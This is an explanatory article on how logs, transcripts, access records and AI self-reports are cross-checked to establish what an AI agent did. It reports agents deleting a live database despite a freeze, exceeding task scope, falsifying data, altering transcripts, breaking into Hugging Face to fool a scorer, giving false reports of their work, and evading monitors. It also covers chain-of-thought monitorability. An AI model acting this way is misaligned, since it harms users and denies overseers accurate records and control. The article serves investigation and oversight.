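# Logs and audit trails for AI systems: how records are cross-checked to establish what a system did

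## What records does an AI system leave, and who holds them?

Logs and audit trails are the records people use to work out what a computer system did. A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as they happen. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides a log into entries that each describe one event, and defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. The draft is meant to replace a 2006 guide, and NIST is still working through public comments on it, according to the agency's *Log Management* page. The term audit trail is used more loosely. An older NIST handbook, *An Introduction to Computer Security*, applies it to any series of records about an operating system, an application or a user's activities. Investigators need a stricter definition, under which an audit trail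 is a set of logs that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later establish who did what, and when.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a request, such as to run a command or fetch a page, and its result. Records matter more for agents than for most software because nobody can reconstruct a run from the program code alone. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Its behaviour still varied between runs when they fixed every variable they could. Given the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing instructions.

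A single download by an AI agent can leave seven records, held by three or four organisations. Suppose someone asks an agent to download a dataset from a hosting site and count its rows. The program that runs the agent sends the instruction to the company that serves the model, and that company logs the request and counts the text processed for billing. The model replies with a tool call for a download command. The program writes the reply into a transcript, the record of one agent run, and executes the command, often inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The operating system starts a process (one running instance of a program) and may log it. The process opens a connection and saves a file. The connection may pass through a proxy, an intermediary server that forwards traffic and records where it went. If the site requires a login, the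 agent presents a credential such as a key or token, and the service that checks the credential may log its use. The hosting site adds the request to its access log, a service's record of the requests it received, with the time, the account or address, and the outcome.

| Layer | What it records | Who holds it | Can the agent write to it? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's request log | Prompts, replies, times, customer account | The company that serves the model, or the cloud firm that resells it | Only in the sense that its own text fills the entries | Whether anything happened after the reply left |
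| Transcript | Instructions, reasoning where available, tool calls and results | Whoever runs the agent program, often on the user's machine | Often yes, if the file sits where the agent's tools can write | Effects that never reached the agent program |
| Host process and file records | Programs started, files opened or changed, connections opened | The owner of the machine, or a cloud firm | Not with ordinary rights; yes with administrator rights | Which agent or instruction lay behind a process |
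| Network and proxy logs | Destination, time, volume of traffic | Whoever runs the network | No, if the proxy runs on a separate machine | Usually, the content of encrypted traffic |
| Identity and credential logs | Which account or token gained access, when, with what permissions | The service that issues or checks the credential | No, though each use of a credential adds an entry | Who or what was using the credential |
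| Visited service's access log | Requests received and their outcome | The visited service | No, beyond the requests it sends | What the requester did with the response |
| Usage or billing meter | Text processed, computing time, cost | The model provider or cloud firm; the customer sees totals | No | What any request was about |

The column on writing is accurate only if the agent has stayed within its permissions. An agent or intruder that gains administrator rights on a machine can access every log stored there.

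### Records close to the model

The model provider's log is the only one in the table that records the exchange with the model as the provider received and answered it, and providers usually keep it only briefly. OpenAI's data documentation for developers says that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as the output of automated classifiers. Their default retention period, the time a holder keeps a record before deleting it, is up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for its programming interface. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a violation of the usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. An investigator who arrives five weeks after an event that no classifier flagged may find that the provider has already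 deleted the exchange.

Some customers leave even fewer records because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero-retention arrangements, under which the provider does not store the content of prompts and replies by default. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases and suggest that providers restrict who qualifies. Anthropic has since limited zero retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, customers with zero retention must accept 30 days of storage to use these models.

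Who holds the stored text depends on how the customer accesses the model. Amazon holds it for customers who buy access through Amazon Bedrock, Google holds it for those who use Google Cloud's agent platform, and Anthropic holds it for direct customers. An investigator therefore needs to know both the model and the access route to know whom to ask. Anthropic also says that whenever one of its staff opens a retained conversation, the access is recorded in a tamper-proof log that the reviewer cannot suppress or modify.

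The transcript usually contains more than the provider's log because it covers what happened between one model reply and the next. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses "transcript" to mean a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Ezell and colleagues also want the inputs and outputs of every other component, including the scaffolding, which is the code that structures the model's input and passes its requests to tools. If a filter removed an error message before the model saw it, the next step would look inexplicable in a transcript that covered only the model's side.

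Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcript was the richest single source in OpenClaw. Each tool call in it shares an identifier with its result, and entries for shell commands may include the duration and the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The transcript contains only the reasoning that the provider chose to send. For some models that is the full text, but providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries and an encrypted version of the rest.

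The agent itself can often reach these files. OpenClaw stores them in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also keeps its transcripts in the home directory, according to Anthropic's documentation. They are stored as plain text for 30 days by default, though the user can shorten this to a single day. Anthropic warns in its guide to that directory that anything passing through a tool ends up in the transcripts, including file contents and pasted text. An agent whose file tools run under the user's account can ordinarily write to that user's folders, and the plain text format does not prevent changes. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation program, writes its logs by default to a subfolder of the directory in which the evaluator started it. The logs are safe if the agent's commands run in a sandbox with no access to that folder, but less so if the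 commands run in the same environment as Inspect.

A transcript also covers only what the agent program can detect. If a tool starts a second program, and that program opens a connection, the transcript may record only the tool's name. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser, whose log may consist of page snapshots that don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

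### Records made outside the agent program

The host machine's records cover some of what the transcript leaves out. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes what an agent program reported from what the machine observed. A shell command in a transcript does not prove that the corresponding process ran, nor does the text of a file prove that the operating system read that file. Machine records also have gaps, since a process's connection to a network address does not show which agent action led to it. Actions can be hard to attribute when two agents issue commands through the same executable, or when a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of the task) shares a process with its parent.

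Better machine-level recording alone does not close this gap. *Agent-Warden* (2026) is a system that tracks the links between processes and files from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but by design it does not cover the model's intent. It can link a file to the processes that touched it, but finding the instruction behind those processes still requires the transcript.

Host records can also be incomplete, because a busy machine produces events faster than some recorders can store them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several systems that record operating-system activity. One of them, CamFlow, slowed file-heavy work by 45% and network-heavy work by 55%, and still lost 95–96% of its logs in two of the test workloads. Another, eAudit, slowed the same kinds of work by 12% and 5.9% and lost no logs in any workload, but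 it does not assemble the events into the graph of causes and effects that an investigator would want. How strongly a missing record suggests that an event did not happen therefore depends a good deal on which recorder was running.

Network logs usually hold less content. Gruber and Hilgert discuss an earlier study by Walker and colleagues of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. The captured traffic included the connections to OpenAI's servers, but the messages were encrypted and Walker's team did not try to decrypt them. The capture therefore showed only that the machine had contacted OpenAI at a certain time. An organisation can configure its proxy to decrypt traffic and log the content, which makes the log far more useful and sensitive.

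Identity logs help establish who acted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of agent A asking agent B to delete a file, which B does. A log that named only B would attribute the deletion entirely to B. The guide therefore recommends logging the caller's verified identity, the task description, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome for every exchange between agents, plus an identifier that links all the steps of a job. Cloud firms keep a related record themselves. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends CloudTrail, the company's log of actions taken through its programming interfaces, as a complement to the agent's own logs.

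The access log of a service the agent visits belongs to another party, the service's operator. OpenAI's documentation states that data sent to third-party services over the network fall under those services' retention policies. The user and the model provider therefore don't control how long the log is kept, and they ordinarily have no right to see it. This separate ownership also makes the log valuable, because the agent can add entries by sending requests but cannot edit existing ones.

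Billing records contain the least detail but may outlast the other records. OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customer content, so a customer who has arranged for OpenAI not to store prompts should still have a count of how much the model processed. That count can show that the system was active on a day for which the transcripts are gone, but not what it did.

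Nobody in this chain holds all of the records. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, each company had logs that the other lacked. Outsiders generally have fewer records than the parties involved. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. The public advisories described the flaw, but the logs, reasoning traces and system documentation that would explain why the assistant complied were not public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. That operator can pass identifiers along and ask others to log them, but it cannot make someone else's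 website keep its access log.

### Why debugging logs make poor evidence

Most logs from agent programs exist to help developers find out why something broke. A developer usually has the system at hand, knows who was using it and can run it again. An investigator may have none of these advantages. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that operators who rely on ordinary debugging logs are less able to contain an intrusion, because agent failures tend to unfold over many steps and several tools.

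Logs often leave out the identities of some agents or components involved in an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows agent B calling an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log omits that agent A delegated the task and that the system chose, at runtime, the third-party component that made the call. From this log, an investigator could identify the immediate executor but not trace the chain of responsibility behind it.

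Missing fields cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, the log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can recover what happened. An auditor may want to check a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval". If every recorded step that could bear on the rule lacks a field needed to check it, for example an approval field, compliance is undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

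Developers also leave events out of their logs to save money and space. They commonly log only errors and exceptions, a practice AWS lists as a fault. This is sensible for debugging but can ruin an investigation, because an agent that succeeds in doing something it should not have done produces no error. Sampling can also leave gaps. Wong and Chen's portable collector takes readings of the machine at intervals, and their measurements confirmed that a process that starts and finishes between two readings can go unrecorded. Frequent readings also slow the work being recorded. Across their three test workloads, the collector raised the median running time by between 62.3% and 408.8%.

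Log messages written as free text are hard to search. A message like "retrying upload, second attempt" makes sense to the developer who wrote it, but searching millions of lines requires named fields for the time, agent, session and operation. Without those fields, an investigator has to guess how developers worded their messages and will miss some.

Debugging logs disappear quickly. AWS advises keeping them for 7 to 14 days, compared with one to seven years for compliance logs. When OpenClaw's logger starts up, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Someone who restarts the assistant two days after an incident to investigate it may therefore destroy part of the evidence.

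### Independent records

Two records support each other only if no single fault or intruder could have produced both. In the dataset example, the transcript contains a tool call at 14:02 and a result showing that the file arrived. The operator's backup of the transcript, made that evening, matches it word for word, which shows that the backup worked. But if the agent program wrote a false entry at 14:02, or someone edited the transcript at 17:00, the backup contains the same falsehood. A backup protects only against changes made after it was taken.

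The transcript can be checked against the hosting site's access log, which shows a request for the same file at 14:02 from the operator's address. For both records to be wrong in the same way, someone would have to have altered one file on the operator's machine and another on a machine run by a different company, or two unrelated faults would have to have produced a record of the same request. Either is possible, but much less likely than a single bad entry being copied into a backup.

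UK AISI's release notes for Inspect list a fix that stops agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. Before the fix, a command could run without appearing in the transcript. Any copy of that transcript would have had the same gap, but the host's process records or a remote server's log could still have held a trace of the command.

Many pairs fall between these cases. OpenClaw writes both a transcript and a runtime log, which share identifiers for tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. That inference is reasonable, but agreement between the two files is weaker support than it looks, because one program writes both on the same machine. More detail does not solve this problem. As Wong and Chen point out, a developer can make an application put almost any fact into its own trace, but the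 trace is still the application's report about itself.

Host records are more reliable than records the agent program writes, because the operating system collects them and a bug in the agent program doesn't affect them. But they are on the same machine as the transcript, and anyone with administrator rights there could change both. OpenClaw's transcripts include billing figures, which show how much text was processed and what it cost. If those figures came from the provider's reply, a match with the provider's invoice is evidence that nobody has since altered them in the transcript, but not that the provider counted correctly.

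Records can also lose their independence after they are written. Many organisations forward their logs to one central store to make searching easier. If the originals then expire, an intruder who controls the store can alter records that came from five separate machines. Even records that remain independent may not establish everything an investigator needs to know. An identity service and a hosting site can both correctly show that a certain token fetched the dataset at 14:02, even though a program other than the agent used the token.

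## Can the AI's own account of what it did be relied on?

The agent program enters tool calls and their results in the transcript, but the model itself writes every statement about what it has done.

A model can describe its own work at several points. It may write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before it acts or answers. When it finishes, it writes a final report for the user. If someone later asks what happened, it writes a new answer.

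None of these is a record of execution. The model generates a final report from its context, which is all the text it can read at that moment. In the dataset example, the context would include the tool result with the row count, so the report would probably repeat the right figure. But the model could still write a different figure, or write that it checked the file for duplicates when the transcript contains no such check.

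A model asked about a run afterward ordinarily has no memory of it beyond the text still in its context. If the program has shortened that text, or the user has opened a new session, the model answers from less information. The wording of the question also becomes part of its input, so an accusing question may lead the model to confess.

Of the accounts an AI gives of its actions, the chain of thought is written closest to the action. It can also influence the action, because the model uses the reasoning it has already written as input for what it writes next. But the calculation that produces each word happens inside the network, so the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the result.

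### Reports and answers checked against the facts

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software-development platform, when the agent deleted a live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, ignored an instruction to wait for human approval and destroyed months of work.

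According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent also told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. Replit's quick-start documentation described the feature as covering database changes, as The Stack pointed out, so Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent's help.

The agent correctly reported that it had deleted production data, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. The successful recovery showed that its claim about rollback was wrong. No log could confirm that the agent had "panicked". The word describes a human state, and the agent may have used it only because people do in such apologies. The self-blame made the agent's account sound candid, but the account overstated the damage. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had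 known then what he had since learned.

Transluce, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken. In a separate exchange, a user asked o3 to read some documents, and it claimed to have needed a whole weekend when it had taken 36 seconds. This claim had no obvious benefit, since the user would have preferred the faster answer. The model may have produced what a person given the same task would plausibly have written. A false report is therefore weak evidence that a model was trying to conceal something.

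Newer models still make false reports, though less often in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test used coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest final messages, such as false claims to have completed an action, verified a result or left work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made such misrepresentations about four times as often as Astra. Another test gave the models a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, and it does not expect the coding test's rates to match those in ordinary use.

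METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at a wider set of cases for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated the incidents on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and on what the agent had done to avoid detection, including lying to users and erasing evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to do so. Some apparently successful runs on METR's longer tasks turned out to involve cheating. The incidents show that the problem recurs across companies, but because METR did not sample ordinary work, they cannot be used to estimate what share of all final reports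 are false.

Even an accurate report of an action can mislead about its effect. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an experiment in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude models emailed charities to promote a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached anyone. An agent could have truthfully reported sending the emails, but only delivery records or replies could show how many people had received them.

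Asking a model follow-up questions does not reliably correct a false account. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote that it might be under evaluation.

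Training can make a model confess more often, but some of its confessions will be false. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to admit when it had broken the rules. Across five tests for hallucination (presenting invented material as fact), the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to a hallucination that had not occurred. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false, so an investigator who relied on a confession alone would sometimes record an event that never happened. The model also could not confess to behaviour that it did not recognise as wrong.

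### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the model's behaviour. They can test this by planting a possible influence, for example by asking a question with and without a hint and checking whether the answers change. If the hint changes the answers but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has omitted a cause. Anthropic published an early set of such experiments in 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which found that models don't always mention the hints that influence their answers.

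OpenAI's tests of Astra include a version of this method. A second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor identifies which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or judges whether Astra found an illegitimate way to pass a coding task. The researchers compare the monitor's judgments with known answers and score it on both the cases it catches and the innocent cases it correctly clears. They call the result monitorability, the extent to which someone reading the reasoning can tell what the model did.

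In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but in two test settings it persisted even in long chains. In those settings, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change. An investigator reading that reasoning would have no reason to look for another explanation.

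Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted influence more often than Sol's on one of these two tests, which concerned a patient's opinion in a health query. The chain of thought therefore does not always reveal more than the final answer, and an investigator should compare the two.

An AI's wording can also obscure what it did. In coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Some low scores also reflect errors by the monitor or by the grader that supplied the known answers.

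A different measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. Among chains of roughly 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

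That chain of thought was authentic and unaltered, but it contained no trace of how the model reached its answer. Astra was following an instruction, so the result does not show that it disguises its reasoning unprompted. But the result does weaken the argument that a model could hardly have produced misleading reasoning even if it had tried, which investigators could make more confidently about older models.

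Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. A short or empty chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of how complex the action was. OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting to turn off Astra's reasoning, but Astra already writes very short chains of thought more often than Sol does.

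OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not apply significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the rise. Outside researchers worry more about later models. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through some layers repeatedly. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might extend this technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

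### What the reasoning can add

Chains of thought are still useful because they can contain intentions and beliefs that server logs don't. In May 2026, during an OpenAI training run, an agent could not find a file it needed and searched the Hugging Face website. Hugging Face's access log could at most have shown the search. The agent's reasoning gave a reason for it, which was that the agent had inferred the exercise might have come from that site, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion.

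The agents' reasoning was also useful in investigating that intrusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts with unsummarised chains of thought. The agents' reasoning about fooling an automated scorer bears on why they attacked Hugging Face. It also showed that they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which would have been very hard to infer from network traffic. Such reasoning still needs checking, because agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

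A model's reasoning can also show whether it considered a limit before crossing it. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack targets outside its assignment. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the scope of the task in every chain of thought but still often exceeded it. It sometimes asked for permission, received only automated messages and went ahead. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated. An access log would show the attack but not that Astra had recognised no person had approved it.

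The same exercises show how hard it is to tell whether a stated belief caused an action. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, which they were, and the institute cannot yet tell how far this affected its actions. In earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments. Researchers can repeat a test with the supposed cause removed, but after an incident they can only approximate this by rerunning the task, and an agent may behave differently each time.

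How much a model's chain of thought helps a monitor depends on whether the model is trying to hide something. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than those with access only to actions and outputs. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, monitors with access to its actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. A sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost none of the sabotage, although the system OpenAI uses in production sometimes gave it too low a priority.

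Models are also limited in what they can hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. METR concluded that the models it examined earlier in 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. A METR researcher playing the role of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The chain of thought is therefore most informative about long, difficult actions and least informative about simple ones that a model can do without writing anything down.

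### Using a self-report as a lead

An investigator can break a model's account into separate claims and look for a record that could contradict each one. In the dataset example, the investigator can check the reported download against the hosting site's access log, and the reported number of rows by counting those in the saved file. A claim to have checked for duplicates should have a matching tool call or process record. If there is none, the claim is probably false when the records are complete and unverified when they have gaps.

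In the Replit case, the agent's admission was a reason to check the database's logs and backups, and its claim about recovery was a reason to check the rollback feature, whether or not the agent was right. Its claim to have panicked didn't point to any record, so an investigator should leave it out of the findings.

An investigator who checks only the actions the agent reported will miss any it left out. The investigator therefore also has to start from the outside records and look for events missing from the agent's account. If the hosting site's log shows two downloads and the agent reported one, the second download needs an explanation, and the investigator has to check any explanation the agent gives.

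## What does an access or download record prove, and about whom?

An investigator who checks an agent's report of what it did against a hosting site's access log has to know what each entry means. An entry may record a successful request even though the complete file never arrived, and the person whose user account appears in the entry may have had nothing to do with the request.

### The fields of one log line

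Suppose the hosting site in the dataset example runs the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used web-server program, and logs requests in Apache's "combined" format. The agent's download would leave a line like this one, which has an invented address, account and file name:

```
203.0.113.7 - mara [07/Oct/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "GET /data/rainfall.csv HTTP/1.1" 200 48210334 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
```

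The line begins with the network address of the client, the program that made the request. According to Apache's *Log Files*, this will be a proxy's address if a proxy is between the user and the server. A company that sends all its employees' and agents' traffic through one proxy can therefore appear as a single address in other people's logs. Some sites place a proxy in front of their own servers and have Apache replace the proxy's address with the client address that the proxy passed on. Apache can log these two addresses separately, so an investigator needs to find out which one a log contains.

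The hyphen after the address marks a missing value. That field is for an identity that the client's own machine reports under an old protocol, and Apache's documentation describes this information as highly unreliable. The next field is the account, "mara". Apache fills it in when the client logs in through the web's built-in password system. If the status code is 401, the server did not accept the login, so the name means little. Sites that use keys or tokens often check them in their own software and record the account in a different log.

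The time in an access log entry is normally when the server received the request. Apache can also log when it wrote the entry, close to the end of the request. For a large file on a slow connection, the two times could be many minutes apart.

The text in quotation marks is the request. GET means the client requested the file. A HEAD request, which is only for details such as the file's size and type, would leave a very similar line even though the server sent none of the file's contents. The code 200 means the request succeeded. Codes beginning with 3 redirect the client, those beginning with 4 indicate a client error, and those beginning with 5 indicate a server error. A server sends the status code before the file, so the log can contain a 200 for a transfer that broke off after the first few kilobytes.

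Apache defines the field containing 48210334 as the size of the response, which differs from the number of bytes sent if, for example, the connection breaks. Apache can log the number of bytes actually sent and mark connections that ended before the response was complete, but the combined format includes neither detail, so this line does not show whether the download finished.

The client supplies the last two fields. The first is for the page that led to the request, and the hyphen means the client gave none. The second is the client's name for itself. Any program can send any name, and an agent that downloads a file with an ordinary Python tool will look like any other Python script. An investigator can use the name to group similar requests, but not to prove which program sent them.

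### From a request to a use

A log entry that mentions a download may record a step before the download. For example, OpenAI's table of events for the Hugging Face intrusion lists agents sending "Git LFS batch download requests" at 19:50 UTC on May 26, 2026, to two Hugging Face datasets, one from OpenAI and one from a third party. Both requests were for the same file.

Git LFS stores large files outside the code repository that refers to them. It identifies each file by a hash, a short value that is computed from the file's contents and changes if they change. To get a file, a client first sends the server a batch request containing the file's hash. The server replies with an address for downloading the file, or with an error if the file is missing or the client lacks permission. The file's contents move only when the client sends a second request, this time to that address.

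The entry for 19:50 therefore shows agents asking where they could get a file. OpenAI's table does not include the servers' replies. At 20:54, the agents ran a Google search for the same identifier, and OpenAI says they had "attempted to download" the file. The search suggests they still did not have it, although an agent might search for information about a file it already had. Hugging Face's record of the second request, if there was one, would be better evidence.

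Some other entries in the table do include the server's response. On July 8, an agent tried to create a folder in Artifactory, the software that supplied packages to OpenAI's research systems. Artifactory returned the code 201, which means it had created the folder, and OpenAI lists this write as confirmed.

Each later step needs its own record:

| Step | Record that supports it | What the record leaves open |
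|---|---|---|
| Requested | The service's access-log entry | Whether the server sent the file |
| Sent | The number of bytes that left the server, and whether the connection broke | Whether they reached the agent or only a proxy |
| Received | A file on the agent's machine with the expected size and hash | Whether any program opened it |
| Opened | The host's record of a process reading the file | Whether the agent opened it, or a virus scanner or backup program did |
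| Used | The transcript, process records, or output that depends on the file's contents | Whether the contents came from this download |

In the dataset example, a correct row count would be good evidence that the agent had used the file. It would be weaker evidence if the site displayed the row count on the dataset's page, because the agent could have copied the number from there.

OpenAI's report distinguishes several of these steps in its account of a substituted container image (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run). Agents published the image and got Artifactory to store it under a trusted image's name. OpenAI confirmed the publication and the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the image. The strength of that finding depends on which records could have shown a fetch. Agents later gained administrator access to Artifactory,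 so a log held only on that server would be weaker evidence than records from the machines that would have run the image.

### Partial transfers, retries and copies

A log can contain more or fewer lines than there were downloads. Download accelerators often request overlapping parts of a file at the same time and drop the connections once they have what they need. According to Apache's wiki, the sizes in the log can then add up to much more than the server sent. Status code 206, which marks a partial response, helps identify these cases. An investigator who estimated the size of a data theft by adding up the size column could overestimate the amount taken several times over.

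Retries have a similar effect. If a connection breaks 90% of the way through a transfer and the client starts again, the log may contain two lines with code 200 and the full file size. A client can also assemble a whole file from many partial responses, none of which looks like a complete download. To tell whether it did, an investigator needs to know which part of the file each request covered. Apache can log this, but the combined format leaves it out.

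A site's log can miss accesses that were served from a cached copy. If a proxy keeps a copy of a file and serves it to the next ten clients, the original site may have one entry for eleven accesses. The other ten appear only in the proxy's log. OpenAI gave some research workloads access to web content through a service called WebCache. If WebCache supplied a stored copy of a page, the page's publisher would have had no record of that access, so an investigator would have needed to check OpenAI's own log.

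A company can use software such as Artifactory to run a mirror, which is a full or partial copy of a package registry. The mirror fetches a package once from the public registry and can then supply it to thousands of machines. The public registry's record shows that the mirror downloaded the package, but not who later installed it from the mirror.

Some downloads involve no user. Security scanners fetch new packages to look for malware, and automated build systems install the same packages every time they test software. *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration* notes that build machines often exist for only a few minutes and have no stored copies. Each new machine may therefore download everything again.

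### What a download count counts

The publisher of a model, dataset or package may see only a total number of downloads, and each site has its own rules for counting them.

Hugging Face counts a model download whenever its servers receive a request for one of certain "query files". By default, these are small files such as config.json, which describes the model's structure. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model may consist of many files, and counting them all would turn one download into several. But HEAD requests count as well as GET requests, so a program that only checks whether config.json exists adds one to the total. Under the default rule, someone who fetches the main model file and skips config.json adds nothing. For models in the GGUF format, every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository may add several downloads.

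For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one network address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Two agents behind the same proxy could therefore count as one download, while one agent that fetched a dataset's files over an hour could count as several. Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted only calls made through its own Python library and left out downloads through a browser or a general download tool, so a rise in a dataset's count across that date may reflect the new rule.

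Organisations can buy more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes an export with one line for each request, giving the time, status code, method, repository, location, declared client and a hash of the user's identity or, if the user was not logged in, of the network address. A publisher can use the hash to recognise a returning account, but cannot work out whose it is. The listed fields include neither the file name nor the number of bytes, so a publisher cannot tell from this export alone whether a request with status code 200 was for a short description or for the model itself.

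Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows the downloading organisation's administrators the total bytes each member downloaded and the date of their latest download, but not which repositories or files they downloaded. Hugging Face keeps this metering data for 90 days. Suppose a publisher sees one account make 40 requests in a day, and an administrator sees a member's total rise by 60 gigabytes that same day. The two records are consistent, but they do not show that the 60 gigabytes came from the publisher's repository.

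The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software, doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them highly inaccurate. Pip, the standard installer, reuses packages it has already downloaded, which lowers the count. Mirrors can raise or lower it, and some people run scripts to inflate it. PyPI does stream its download logs to a public table, according to its *BigQuery Datasets*. Each row gives the time, the package and version, and the program that fetched it. People can install public packages without logging in, so there is usually no account to record.

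Mirrors distort download figures most for new packages. Active mirrors fetch each new release soon after it appears, so PyPI Stats' *FAQs* tells package authors to expect many more mirror downloads on release days. Popular packages can be undercounted, because a mirror may supply many users whose downloads PyPI doesn't record.

The share of downloads made by mirroring programs can vary widely. In *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data*, the developer hugovk broke down one day's 1.3 billion downloads by the program that made them. Bandersnatch, the most active mirroring program, accounted for about 0.5%. Estève's *PyPI in the face* lists 2,214 downloads in March 2025 for skore, then a fairly new package. Bandersnatch made 771 of them, or about 35%, while pip and uv, the two most common installation programs, together made 29%. Three months later, the share made by pip and uv had risen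 to 72%. The early total was therefore a poor measure of how many people were trying the package.

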